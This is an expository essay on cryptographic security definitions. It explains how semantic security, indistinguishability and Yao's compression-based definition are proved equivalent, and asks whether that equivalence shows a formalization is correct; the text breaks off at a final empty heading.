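# Equivalent independent definitions as evidence that a security formalization is correct

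## What a security definition is and what it means for two to be equivalent

A security definition is a mathematical condition that a system must meet to count as secure. Cryptography had no such definitions for most of its history. Someone designed a cipher, others attacked it, and confidence in it grew as long as the attacks failed. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates the change to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for encryption to keep a message private. Andrew Yao proposed a different definition at about the same time. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, then proved that Yao's definition and two by Goldwasser and Micali are equivalent, meaning that any system that satisfies one also satisfies the other two. They wrote that this equivalence "provides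 evidence that the right formalization of the notion of security has been ...".

The theorem relates mathematical definitions to one another, and anyone with the training can check it. The conclusion that the definitions are right can't be proved, because it relates them to an informal idea, what people mean when they call a message secret. Bad definitions can also be equivalent. Suppose one definition calls encryption secure when nobody can work out the key. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, point out that a scheme which ignores its key and sends the message in plain text passes this test. Suppose a second definition calls encryption secure when nobody can work out the key written backwards. The two definitions are equivalent, and the useless scheme satisfies both. If the agreement of Goldwasser, Micali and Yao is better evidence than this, the reason must lie in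 how they arrived at their definitions, and how much better it is depends on what "right" means.

### Adversaries, advantage and the two errors of a test

Under most security definitions, a scheme is secure if, in Katz and Lindell's words, "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". An adversary is any algorithm that tries to defeat the system within stated limits on what it can see or request and how long it can run. For example, an eavesdropper that only reads ciphertexts (encrypted messages) has less power than an adversary that can also obtain the encryption of any message it chooses. The definition doesn't limit the adversary's strategy, because designers have often guessed wrong about how attackers will proceed.

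An adversary's advantage measures how much better it does than it could by guessing. Rogaway illustrates this with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. Take a hopeless generator that turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros. The adversary receives one 200-bit string, which comes either from the generator or from 200 fair coin flips, and outputs 1 for "generator" or 0 for "coin flips". Its advantage is

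Pr(output 1, given the generator) − Pr(output 1, given coin flips).

An adversary that outputs 1 exactly when it receives 200 zeros always recognizes the generator, and mistakes coin flips for it with probability 2^−200. Its advantage is 1 − 2^−200, which is almost the maximum of 1. An adversary that ignores the string and picks its answer at random outputs 1 with the same probability in both cases, so its advantage is 0.

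A statistician would call this game a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the string came from coin flips. Rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true is a false alarm, and failing to reject it when it is false is a missed detection. For the adversary that looks for zeros, the false-alarm rate is 2^−200 and the missed-detection rate is 0. If α is the false-alarm rate and β is the missed-detection rate, the advantage is (1 − β) − α, or 1 − α − β. Tests with different error rates can have the same advantage. For example, a test that never misses but raises a false alarm half the time has advantage 0.5, and so does a test that never raises a false alarm but misses half the time. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people, amounts to a constraint on both error rates at once.

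No generator is secure against an adversary with unlimited time. If a generator stretches 100 bits to 200, the adversary can run it on all 2^100 seeds and check whether the string it was given is among the results, which gives it an advantage of at least 1 − 2^−100. Cryptographers therefore usually consider only efficient adversaries, those whose running time is at most some polynomial in a security parameter n, a number such as the key length that users can raise for more protection. The usual requirement is that every efficient adversary's advantage be negligible, meaning that for every exponent c, it is below n^−c for all large enough n. For example, 2^−n is negligible, and it stays below n^−10 from n = 59 onward. The function 1/n^100 is not negligible, because it never falls below 1/n^101. A negligible quantity multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible, so an efficient adversary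 cannot gain a significant chance of success by repeating its attack.

### Two implications and what a reduction loses

To prove that two security definitions are equivalent, one shows that each implies the other, usually by reduction. A reduction showing that definition A implies definition B is a procedure that turns any adversary that breaks B into one that breaks A, so a scheme that satisfies A must also satisfy B.

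Pseudorandom generators again give a small example. A generator is unpredictable if no efficient adversary, given the beginning of an output, can guess the next bit noticeably better than half the time. Suppose some efficient adversary guesses the next bit with probability ½ + δ. A distinguisher, an adversary that tries to tell generator output from coin flips, can give this adversary the beginning of a string and output 1 if the guess matches the next bit. The distinguisher outputs 1 with probability ½ + δ on the generator's output and exactly ½ on coin flips, so its advantage is also δ. Therefore, a generator whose output no efficient adversary can tell from coin flips must also be unpredictable.

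Conversely, a distinguisher with advantage δ on N-bit strings can be turned into an adversary that guesses one bit of the generator's output, but with a smaller advantage. The proof uses N + 1 kinds of string. The first is pure coin flips, the second takes only its first bit from the generator, the third takes its first two, and so on up to pure generator output. The distinguisher's probability of outputting 1 rises by δ from the first kind to the last, so it rises by at least δ/N at some step. The two kinds of string at that step differ only in the source of one bit, and an adversary can use the difference to guess that bit with probability at least ½ + δ/N. For 200-bit strings, an advantage of 0.02 shrinks to 0.0001. Since N is at most polynomial in the security parameter, this loss cannot make a non-negligible advantage negligible, so the two definitions are equivalent.

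Equivalence in this sense is fairly coarse. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) compared four definitions of security against an adversary that can request encryptions of messages of its choice. Polynomial-time reductions connect all four, but when Bellare and colleagues calculated exactly how much security each reduction loses, some of the definitions proved stronger than others. That difference may matter to a user choosing a key length.

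### Perfect secrecy, stated two ways

The simplest equivalence in cryptography is older than any of this and involves no loss. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined perfect secrecy for an adversary with unlimited computing power. Reyzin's cryptography lecture notes, *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, state it in two ways. In both, the sender draws a key at random, independently of the message. M is the message, C is the ciphertext, and Enc(m) is the encryption of a particular message m under the random key.

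One statement concerns what an eavesdropper believes. The ciphertext leaves the probability of each message unchanged:

Pr(M = m | C = c) = Pr(M = m)

for every message m, every ciphertext c that can occur, and every way of assigning probabilities to the messages beforehand. Call this *unchanged beliefs*.

The other statement concerns only the cipher. Every message gives the same distribution of ciphertexts:

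Pr(Enc(m₁) = c) = Pr(Enc(m₂) = c)

for every two messages m₁ and m₂ and every ciphertext c. Call this *identical ciphertexts*.

Bayes' rule connects them:

Pr(M = m | C = c) = Pr(M = m) × Pr(Enc(m) = c) / Pr(C = c).

The denominator, Pr(C = c), is the average of Pr(Enc(m) = c) over all messages, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose the ciphertext has the same distribution whichever message is encrypted. Then, for any ciphertext c that can occur, Pr(Enc(m) = c) is the same for every message m. Pr(C = c) is an average of these equal probabilities, so it has the same value. The ratio Pr(Enc(m) = c) / Pr(C = c) in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and seeing c doesn't change an observer's beliefs about which message was encrypted.

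Now assume unchanged beliefs. Let m₁ and m₂ be any two messages, each with probability ½, and let c be any ciphertext. If c never occurs, both messages produce it with probability 0. If c does occur, the left side of Bayes' rule equals Pr(M = m₁), and dividing both sides by that probability gives Pr(Enc(m₁) = c) = Pr(C = c). The same step for m₂ gives Pr(Enc(m₂) = c) = Pr(C = c). Both messages therefore produce c with the same probability, so the definition of identical ciphertexts holds. This half of the proof needs the freedom to choose the message probabilities. If the definition covered only an eavesdropper who already knew the message for certain, every cipher would satisfy it, since no ciphertext could change that eavesdropper's beliefs.

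The one-time pad on a single bit illustrates both statements. The key k is a fair coin flip, and the ciphertext is m ⊕ k, which equals m when k is 0 and the opposite bit when k is 1. Each message produces each ciphertext with probability ½, so the ciphertext has the same distribution for both messages. Suppose the eavesdropper thinks beforehand that the message is 1 with probability 0.9, and then sees ciphertext 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the message is 1 is still 0.9 × ½ / ½ = 0.9.

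If the coin is biased, both statements fail, as they must if they are equivalent. Suppose k is 0 with probability 0.75. Then message 0 produces ciphertext 0 with probability 0.75, and message 1 produces it with probability 0.25. On seeing ciphertext 0, the same eavesdropper lowers the probability of message 1 from 0.9 to 0.75. An adversary that guesses that the message equals the ciphertext has a false-alarm rate of 0.25 and a missed-detection rate of 0.25, so its advantage is 0.5.

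Two definitions can be similar without being equivalent. LibreTexts' *How to Compare/Contrast Security Definitions*, by Mike Rosulek, compares the condition that every message produce the same distribution of ciphertexts with the stricter condition that this distribution be uniform. The stricter condition implies the looser one, but the converse is false. Rosulek shows this by adding the bits 00 to the end of every one-time pad ciphertext. All messages still produce the same distribution, but it is no longer uniform, because a uniformly random string ends in 00 only a quarter of the time. A proof that some system satisfies one definition but not another is called a separation. The scheme is contrived, but adding two constant bits doesn't reduce secrecy, so here the separation is evidence against the stricter condition as a definition of secrecy.

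Reyzin draws much the same conclusion from Shannon's case as Micali and colleagues drew from theirs: if two definitions both seem intuitively right, their equivalence gives "some level of assurance" that they are correct. For perfect secrecy, that assurance is modest because the two definitions are only a line of algebra apart, which makes them close to rewordings of each other. Both also leave out key reuse. They cover one message under a fresh key, but a sender who uses a one-time pad twice lets an eavesdropper combine the ciphertexts and learn where the two messages differ.

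Perfect secrecy also requires a key at least as long as the message. Any ciphertext that can occur must be a possible encryption of every message, or else seeing it would rule some message out. A given key decrypts that ciphertext to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. To avoid needing such long keys, cryptographers turned to definitions that consider only efficient adversaries. The corresponding equivalence for these definitions takes far more work to prove, and Reyzin remarks that many people find it surprising.

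### Three things "correct" could mean

In *An Obsession with Definitions*, Rogaway (2019) argues that a definition can be wrong, chiefly when it fails to model what people want or need it to model. Rogaway dismisses as sophistry the objection that a definition cannot be correct or incorrect because it only fixes the meaning of a word. Rosulek partly accepts the objection, saying that a definition in mathematics cannot really be wrong but can fail to capture an intuition or be less useful than its author hoped. Rogaway's criterion leaves open what people want, and there are at least three answers.

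A definition may be correct because it matches the informal idea, but this is harder to achieve than it sounds. Katz and Lindell have often asked students to define secure encryption, and the answers tend to follow a certain order. After the suggestion about the key, students propose that no adversary should be able to find the message. A scheme that reveals 90 percent of an employment contract meets this definition, even if the revealed part includes the salary. Students then propose that no adversary should learn any single character, but this still allows a scheme to leak whether the salary exceeds $100,000. Next they propose that no adversary should learn "meaningful information", but what is meaningful depends on the use. The definition that avoids these problems requires that no adversary can compute any function of the message from the ciphertext. Equivalence helps here if one of the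 definitions already has a strong claim to match the informal idea, because the others then have the same claim. Alan Turing used equivalence this way to defend his definition of computation, with the proviso that the new definition have greater intuitive appeal.

A definition may instead be correct because it rules out the attacks that matter in practice. Some smart cards used encryption schemes with valid security proofs, yet attackers recovered the keys by measuring how much power the cards drew. Katz and Lindell blame a mismatch between the definition and the device, and find no fault in the definition or the proofs themselves. Koblitz and Menezes (2013) are harsher in *Another look at security definitions*, arguing that definitions with "an appealing logical elegance" overlook many types of attack and give no comprehensive model of what adversaries do. An equivalence proof offers little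 protection against such omissions, because if none of the definitions accounts for power measurements, the theorem doesn't either.

Finally, a definition might be correct because it is useful to theory, in that it supports proofs, leads to better designs and gives researchers a common language. Rogaway measures a definition's worth mainly by its use, and thinks this is best judged in retrospect. The standard definition for block ciphers, which encrypt fixed-size chunks of data, lets the adversary request encryptions far more freely than most real attackers could. Rogaway defends it anyway, because existing ciphers seem to meet it, simple constructions follow from it, and more realistic alternatives have produced less. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012), Rogaway adds that people invent definitions to serve a community rather than discover them, which is hard to reconcile with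 the idea that somebody has "reached" a right formalization.

A definition can be widely used without being correct in the other two senses. In 2012 Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks proposed a definition for encryption that processes a message piece by piece as it arrives and should stay safe even if a user repeats a value meant to be used once. Within two years, designers claimed that a dozen entries in an international design competition satisfied it. Rogaway describes an attack that the definition permits. The system adds a secret ending to a message before encrypting the whole, and an adversary who can choose the start of the message recovers the entire secret with a few requests. Rogaway acknowledges that the intuition that a definition should rule out this attack may be wrong, since every scheme of this kind might be vulnerable to it.

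## The proof that semantic security and indistinguishability coincide

Katz and Lindell's students end up requiring that no adversary can compute any function of the message from the ciphertext. This is the semantic security of Goldwasser and Micali. They published it together with another definition, indistinguishability, under which no efficient adversary can tell which of two messages the sender encrypted. Any scheme that meets one definition also meets the other, although indistinguishability looks weaker because it concerns one yes-or-no question about two known messages, while semantic security covers every question about every kind of message.

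### Why encryption needs coin tosses

Both definitions respond to a weakness in early public-key encryption. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key encryption in 1976. Each user publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps a second key private to decrypt them. Early schemes such as RSA encrypted a message by applying a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without secret information. The same message therefore always produced the same ciphertext.

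In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), Goldwasser and Micali compared encrypting with a function that is hard to reverse to covering a face with a handkerchief. Mothers and close friends can still recognize the person, and strangers can still see height and hair color. Similarly, a function that is hard to reverse on random numbers may be easy to reverse on English sentences, and an eavesdropper who can't recover a whole message may still recover every other bit of it.

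If there are only a few possible messages, an eavesdropper can find the right one without reversing the encryption. In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, Sloan (1986) gives the example of a message that is a whole number from 0 to 10. Since the encryption key is public, the eavesdropper can encrypt all eleven numbers and see which result matches the ciphertext. A larger set of messages makes this attack slower, but some information still leaks. When each message has exactly one ciphertext, the last bit of that ciphertext is a function of the message, and anyone can read it. Sloan doesn't claim that this function is interesting, but its exposure means that no deterministic public-key scheme can meet a definition that forbids learning any function of the message.

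Goldwasser and Micali wanted to let two people play poker over the telephone with encrypted cards. There are only 52 cards, and a player who learned just the suit or color of a hidden card could spoil the game. Richard Lipton had already found that an earlier protocol for this game leaked one bit of information about the cards.

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) solves this problem by having the sender toss coins while encrypting, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. The receiver multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product N, along with a number y that isn't a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random x and sends x² mod N (the remainder when x² is divided by N) if the bit is 0, or y·x² mod N if it is 1. Anyone who knows the primes can easily tell squares from non-squares, and the scheme's security rests on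 the assumption that nobody else can do so efficiently.

With the toy primes 7 and 11, N is 77, and y = 6 works. The sender can encrypt 0 as 4 (from x = 2) or 25 (from x = 5), and can encrypt 1 as 24 or 73 from the same two values of x. The receiver divides the ciphertext by 7 and checks whether the remainder is one of the squares, which are 1, 2 and 4. Both 4 and 25 leave 4, so they decrypt to 0, while 24 and 73 leave 3, so they decrypt to 1. Each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts here. Primes of realistic size give so many that an eavesdropper who encrypts a guess will almost never produce the sender's ciphertext, even if the guess is right. The drawback is that each bit of the message becomes a number about as long as N.

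### What users want and what designers can test

Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, explains why "the ciphertext reveals nothing" is hard to define mathematically. An adversary may already know that the message is in English, and still knowing this after seeing the ciphertext doesn't mean the encryption failed. Semantic security therefore compares the adversary's success with what it could have achieved without the ciphertext.

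Let m be a message drawn from some probability distribution, and let f be any function of the message. For an employment contract, f(m) might be 1 if the salary exceeds $100,000 and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability of the most likely value of f(m). Someone who hasn't seen the ciphertext can be right with probability p by always naming that value, and can't do better. A scheme is semantically secure if, for every distribution of messages, every function f, every efficient adversary A and every exponent c,

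Pr(A(pk, Enc(m)) = f(m)) < p + n^−c

for all large enough n. Here pk is the public key, and the probability takes in the choice of message and keys as well as the coin tosses of the encryption and the adversary.

The definition puts almost no restriction on f. It can be the whole message, its first bit or a verdict on the salary. In their 1982 paper, Goldwasser and Micali considered only yes-or-no properties that are easy to compute, but by 1984 they allowed functions that no algorithm can compute. This generality makes the definition attractive to users, who don't have to say in advance which facts about their messages are sensitive, but awkward for a designer, who would have to consider every function and every distribution.

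Indistinguishability involves neither. Take two messages m₀ and m₁ of the same length, toss a fair coin i, and encrypt mᵢ. A scheme has indistinguishable encryptions if, for every efficient distinguisher T, every exponent c, all large enough n and every such pair of messages,

Pr(T(pk, m₀, m₁, Enc(mᵢ)) = i) < ½ + n^−c.

The distinguisher is given both messages and must decide which one the ciphertext encrypts. Goldwasser and Micali described the attack using two adversaries: a message-finder, which searches for a vulnerable pair, and a line-tapper, which tries to tell their encryptions apart. Deterministic public-key encryption fails this test because the line-tapper can encrypt m₀ and compare the result with the ciphertext. Haitner (2012), in *Foundation of Cryptography*, calls indistinguishability less intuitive than semantic security but easier to work with.

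Semantic security and indistinguishability adapt Shannon's two statements of perfect secrecy to efficient adversaries. Semantic security corresponds to the statement that seeing the ciphertext leaves an observer's beliefs about the message unchanged, and indistinguishability to the statement that every message produces the same distribution of ciphertexts. Bayes' rule connects Shannon's statements in one line, but it doesn't help here. As Reyzin points out, the public key and the ciphertext together completely determine the message, so an observer with unlimited time would always become certain of it. The message is protected because no efficient adversary can use this information, so a proof has to work with what such adversaries can do.

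### From semantic security to indistinguishability

Suppose a scheme doesn't have indistinguishable encryptions. Then there is an efficient distinguisher T that, for infinitely many n, identifies which of some pair of messages, m₀ and m₁, was encrypted with probability at least ½ + n^−c. Semantic security covers every distribution of messages, including the one that assigns probability ½ to each of m₀ and m₁. Let f(m₀) = 0 and f(m₁) = 1. Without the ciphertext, the best guess at f(m) is right half the time, so p = ½. An adversary that runs T and repeats its answer is right with probability at least ½ + n^−c, which breaks semantic security. Semantic security therefore implies indistinguishability, without any loss of advantage in the reduction.

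In *Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2001) describes indistinguishability as, in a sense, the special case of semantic security with two equally likely messages. The proof that semantic security implies indistinguishability depends on the freedom to choose that distribution, as did one half of the proof for perfect secrecy. Goldwasser and Micali had proved only the converse, and when Sloan wrote out the proof of this direction, the original definitions needed a small repair for it to work.

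### From a predictor to a distinguisher

The converse takes more thought. Suppose that an adversary A can predict f(m) from the ciphertext with probability at least p + n^−c. A might, for example, be good at guessing whether a salary exceeds $100,000. A distinguisher has a different task, which is to say which of two particular contracts the sender encrypted. Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, found a short way to use one for the other. Draw m₀ and m₁ independently from the distribution on which A succeeds, and encrypt one of them. The distinguisher T then takes these steps:

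1. Run A on the ciphertext and call its answer g.
2. If g equals f(m₀) but not f(m₁), output 0.
3. If g equals f(m₁) but not f(m₀), output 1.
4. Otherwise, toss a fair coin and output the result.

To find how often T is right, suppose the ciphertext encrypts m₀, so the right output is 0. The other case is symmetric because both messages come from the same distribution. Let X be 1 if g = f(m₀) and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if g = f(m₁) and 0 otherwise.

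| X | Y | Probability that T outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | ½ |

In every row, the last entry equals ½ + ½(X − Y). The average of X is the probability that g = f(m₀), and the average of Y is the probability that g = f(m₁). T is therefore right with probability

½ + ½(Pr(g = f(m₀)) − Pr(g = f(m₁))).

The first probability inside the brackets is A's success rate on the encrypted message, which is at least p + n^−c by assumption. The second is the probability that g is correct for a message that was not used to produce the ciphertext. This is at most p, because the ciphertext gives A no information about that message. The difference is therefore at least n^−c, so T is right with probability at least ½ + n^−c/2.

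This is an average over randomly drawn pairs, so at least one pair must match or exceed it, and the encryptions of that pair are distinguishable.

Suppose that half of a firm's contracts give a salary above $100,000, and that A is right about this 60% of the time. Then g matches f(m₀) with probability 0.6 and f(m₁) with probability 0.5, so T is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55. T is right less often than A because half the time the two contracts fall on the same side of $100,000. A's answer then fits both or neither, so T has to guess and is right 50% of the time. When the contracts fall on different sides, T is right whenever A is, which is 60% of the time, so T's overall average is 55%.

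The coin toss and the subtraction also keep easy predictions from raising T's probability of being right. If 90% of the contracts give a salary above $100,000, an adversary that ignores the ciphertext and always answers "above" is right 90% of the time. Its answer also fits the other contract 90% of the time, so T is right with probability exactly ½. If an adversary that reads the ciphertext is right 95% of the time, T is right with probability at least 0.525.

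Dodis and Ruhl report that the advantage only halves, from n^−c to n^−c/2, whereas it falls to n^−2c in Goldwasser and Micali's original reduction. To guarantee that no predictor beats the best blind guess by more than 2^−40, a designer using the newer reduction need only show that no distinguisher beats a coin toss by more than 2^−41. The older reduction would require a bound of around 2^−80. The halving is partly a result of the units used. Advantage as defined earlier, the difference between two probabilities of outputting 1, is twice a distinguisher's margin over a coin toss. On that scale, the distinguisher that is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1, the same as the predictor's margin over guessing.

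The original proof lost more of A's advantage because it worked by sampling. Goldwasser and Micali fixed one message and searched for another on which A's answers are distributed noticeably differently. Such messages can't be too rare, because an adversary that answered in much the same way on nearly every ciphertext would effectively be guessing without the ciphertext. Their distinguisher then tests for a single answer v that A gives more often on encryptions of one message than of the other. But A's advantage may be spread over many possible answers, and the distinguisher captures only the part that falls on v, which may be as small as the square of the full advantage.

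### Functions that nobody can check

The shorter proof covers fewer functions. In steps 2 and 3, T must decide whether g equals f(m₀) and whether it equals f(m₁). If that takes longer than polynomial time, T isn't an efficient distinguisher, and the definition of indistinguishability doesn't apply to it. Dodis and Ruhl therefore restrict f to functions whose values are short and can be checked by an efficient procedure that, given a message and a proposed value, accepts only the correct value.

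This condition is weaker than being able to compute f. If the message is a large number and f(m) is the list of its prime factors, anyone can check a proposed list by multiplying the factors together and testing each for primality, but finding the list is believed to be hard.

Dodis and Ruhl defend the restriction by asking how a guess would help an adversary who can't verify it. That isn't entirely convincing, because people profit from guesses they can't verify. Suppose an airline encrypts a large scheduling problem m, and f(m) is the cost of the best possible schedule. No one knows an efficient way to check that a proposed cost is the lowest possible, even given the whole problem. A competitor who used the ciphertext to find that cost, or even to guess it correctly more often than chance, would still have learned something valuable.

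Goldwasser and Micali's sampling proof did not need the restriction, because their distinguisher uses only A's answers and never evaluates f. A later, shorter argument also covers arbitrary functions and avoids the squared loss. It starts from a slightly different statement of semantic security, which Lindell sets out. For every efficient adversary A that sees the ciphertext, there must be an efficient algorithm S, called a simulator, that does almost as well without it. Both A and S receive the length of the message and any side information h(m) that may have leaked in other ways, such as the firm's total payroll.

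The simulator generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as m, runs A on the resulting ciphertext and outputs whatever A outputs. This ciphertext contains no information about m except its length. If A does about as well on it as on the real ciphertext, then the real ciphertext gives A almost no help beyond revealing that length.

Suppose instead that A is right noticeably more often on real ciphertexts than on dummy ones, by a margin δ. This margin is an average over messages, so it is at least δ for some message x. We can then build a distinguisher B for x and the dummy message. B stores f(x) and the side information h(x) as fixed strings. It runs A on the ciphertext it receives and outputs 1 exactly when A's answer equals f(x). On encryptions of x, B outputs 1 as often as A is right about x, and on encryptions of zeros, as often as the simulator is right about x. B's advantage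 is therefore at least δ. If the scheme has indistinguishable encryptions, δ must be negligible.

B never computes or checks f. In the airline example, the string would be a sum of money, and B only checks whether A outputs the same sum. The proof would be the same even if f were uncomputable, because each value of f is still just a string. Vadhan and Rosen (2006), in *Private-Key Encryption*, add the step that leads back to Goldwasser and Micali's version of the definition. Without side information, the simulator receives nothing that depends on m, so it is right with probability at most p. A's success probability can therefore exceed p by at most a negligible amount.

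The argument requires that adversaries may contain fixed strings that nobody has shown how to find. These adversaries, which cryptographers call non-uniform, may carry a different string for each value of n, as long as its length is polynomial in n. Goldwasser and Micali also modeled adversaries this way, as circuits built for a particular n. They reasoned that an eavesdropper can choose a method of attack after seeing the public key, and so can tailor it to the size of that key. Because the string is fixed, the argument also requires f to be fixed before the adversary sees the public key, as it is in Lindell's version. Goldwasser and Micali let the adversary choose f after seeing the key, so f(x) could differ from key to key and no single string would work.

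Laur, in *A Connection between Indistinguishability and Semantic Security*, gives time and advantage bounds for a related proof that also covers every function. If no distinguisher running for time 2t has an advantage above ε, then no predictor running for time t beats the best blind guess by more than ε. The time doubles because the distinguisher runs the predictor and compares its answer with a stored string. Laur regards the use of strings and messages that are shown to exist but not constructed as both the main strength and the main weakness of such proofs. The proofs need no assumptions about f or the distribution of messages, but they don't supply a working distinguisher. This matters if the adversary can influence what the sender encrypts, as one side in a war influences the other side's communications. For that setting, Laur requires that f be efficiently computable and that messages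 be easy to sample. Beame (2006), in *Semantic Security vs Indistinguishability Security*, proves a version of the theorem with conditions of this kind.

Because of Dodis and Ruhl's restriction, anyone who has the predictor, a supply of typical messages and a way to check f can run their distinguisher. Their defense of the restriction doesn't mention this benefit.

### Why the messages must have equal length

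Both definitions allow a ciphertext to reveal the length of the message, since no scheme that accepts messages of any length can hide it completely. Suppose encryptions of a one-bit message are at most 1,000 bits long. Fewer than 2^1001 strings are that short, and each decrypts to only one message, so nearly all of the 2^2000 messages of 2,000 bits must have longer ciphertexts. An adversary could tell such a message from the one-bit message from the length of the ciphertext. If the definition of indistinguishability allowed pairs of messages with different lengths, every scheme that accepts messages of any length would fail it.

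The size of a ciphertext often reveals the length of the message. Goldwasser and Micali avoid this problem by assuming that all messages have the same length for a given value of the security parameter. Vadhan and Rosen allow lengths to vary but compare only pairs of equal length. Without such a rule, if f(m) were the length of m, Dodis and Ruhl's reduction would turn a successful predictor into a distinguisher that separates only messages of different lengths, which doesn't count as a break.

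The simulation argument handles the exception by giving the simulator the length of m as an extra input. The simulator needs it to encrypt a dummy of the same size, because A might behave differently if the sizes didn't match. Suppose the only possible messages are "yes" and "no", and the sender doesn't pad them to a common length. The simulator can then work out the message from its length alone. The real adversary can do no better, so by this definition the ciphertext reveals nothing beyond the length, even though the eavesdropper knows the answer.

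### What designers prove and what users receive

Goldreich calls indistinguishability a "technical definition" that is useful because it is equivalent to semantic security and easier to work with. On this view it is a tool for proving semantic security, not a rival account of secrecy. Both definitions also come from Goldwasser and Micali. Dodis and Ruhl concluded from their own short proof of the equivalence that the two are much more alike than cryptographers had believed. The length of the original proof had made them seem very different. These points weaken the equivalence as evidence that security has been formalized correctly. Yao's definition, which starts from data compression, is a better candidate for independent support. The equivalence of Goldwasser and Micali's definitions has mattered more for letting designers establish semantic security by proving indistinguishability.

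Goldwasser and Micali used the theorem to prove their own scheme semantically secure. They supposed that an adversary could tell apart the encryptions of two messages, then changed the first message into the second one bit at a time. As with the strings that mixed generator output and coin flips, at least one step must account for at least an average share of the adversary's advantage. Since only one encrypted bit changes in that step, the adversary can be used to tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, which in this scheme means telling squares from non-squares modulo N. If nobody can do that efficiently, the scheme has indistinguishable encryptions. Semantic security then follows from the theorem for every function and every distribution of messages, with no further work on the scheme.

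The same route helps when a sender encrypts many messages under one public key. Suppose an adversary can tell the encryptions of one list of ten messages from those of another. Changing the first list into the second one message at a time takes ten replacements, and at least one of them must account for at least a tenth of the adversary's advantage. An adversary against a single message can exploit that replacement, because it can encrypt the other nine messages itself with the public key. So a public-key scheme that is secure for one message is also secure for many. Goldreich sets this as an exercise and warns that proving it directly from semantic security may be "dreadful".

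Someone who builds a larger protocol on top of the encryption usually wants to rely on semantic security. Reyzin notes that it can be much more powerful in proofs about such protocols, because it rules out learning any interesting function of the message. A poker player, for example, might try to learn a hidden card's suit, its color, or whether it beats a queen. To rule out all these attacks without considering each one separately, Goldwasser and Micali only had to show that telling an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 is as hard as a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve efficiently since Gauss described it in 1801.

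## Yao's third definition and the changes that made all three agree

Semantic security and indistinguishability come from the same two authors, and a short proof connects them. Yao's definition came instead from information theory. Shannon's theory counts all the information in a signal, however hard it is to extract, whereas Yao (1982) studied information "that can be accessed through a feasible computation". Applied to encryption, this means that ciphertexts hide their messages if two people who both have the ciphertexts still need as many bits to communicate the messages as they would without them.

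### What Alice must send Bob

Suppose Alice must tell Bob the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and both know that each answer is "yes" with probability 0.9. She can use fewer than one bit per answer on average by giving short codes to likely runs of answers. Shannon proved that the lowest possible average is the entropy of the source, which here is about 0.47 bits per answer, so a good code needs about 470 bits.

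Yao's definition adds ciphertexts and a limit on computing power. In the form that Sloan gave it, it works as follows:

1. Fix a distribution of n-bit messages that Alice and Bob both know. Alice receives a batch of n^k messages drawn from it, for some constant k.
2. Alice compresses the batch into one string and sends it to Bob, who must recover every message, except with negligible probability. Both must be efficient. The cost C(M) is the lowest average number of bits per message with which any such pair can manage this.
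3. Now give both of them the public key and an encryption of every message in the batch, but not the decryption key. The lowest average is now C(M | Enc(M)).
4. The scheme is secure if, for every distribution of messages, C(M) exceeds C(M | Enc(M)) by at most a negligible amount.

If the messages are random bytes and each ciphertext reveals the first bit of its message, Alice can leave that bit out and send Bob 7 bits per message instead of 8. If the scheme sends messages in plain text, she doesn't need to send him any bits beyond the ciphertext. The same would be true of every public-key scheme if Bob had unlimited time.

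Sloan adds the technical condition that an efficient program must be able to separate several of Alice's transmissions written one after another. Otherwise the end of a transmission could convey information that isn't counted in its length. For example, Alice could send one random bit by transmitting nothing for 0 and a single digit for 1, using half a bit on average.

This definition has no adversary. Alice and Bob cooperate, Alice already knows the messages, and nobody tries to guess a function of a message or tell two messages apart. In *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy (2012) discuss a closely related definition, which counts the bits needed to encode a message before and after seeing the ciphertext. They call the intuition behind it "alien to cryptographers" and say it isn't clear why it should measure privacy in the sense of semantic security.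 Yao's definition is independent of Goldwasser and Micali's in its aim and methods, but he knew of their work when he proposed it, since he suggested that it implies semantic security.

Outside encryption, the two ideas can come apart. Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007), in *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*, compared two ways to measure how random a string appears to an efficient observer. One asks how much real randomness a distribution could have and still be indistinguishable from the string's distribution. The other, due to Yao, asks how far an efficient algorithm can compress the string. Hsiao and colleagues took the output of a pseudorandom generator and attached a proof that it came from the generator, of a kind that reveals nothing about the seed. Anyone can check the proof, so an observer can easily tell such strings from truly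 random ones. But checking the proof doesn't help anyone shorten the string, because that would take something like the seed. If the generator stretches 100 bits to 10,000, the result has at most 301 bits of entropy by the first measure and at least 10,000 by Yao's. (The construction needs a random string that everyone can see, and the same assumption about squares as Goldwasser and Micali's scheme.)

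The opposite case can't occur. Karanko's *Different Flavours of HILL Pseudoentropy and Yao Incompressibility Entropy* reviews proofs that a string with high entropy by the indistinguishability measure is also hard to compress, with a loss that depends on which published version of each measure one uses. So nobody could have assumed that a definition based on compression would agree with one based on indistinguishability. For encryption they do agree, and the proof relies on Yao's definition covering every distribution of messages, including those with only two possible messages.

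### From a distinguisher to a saved bit

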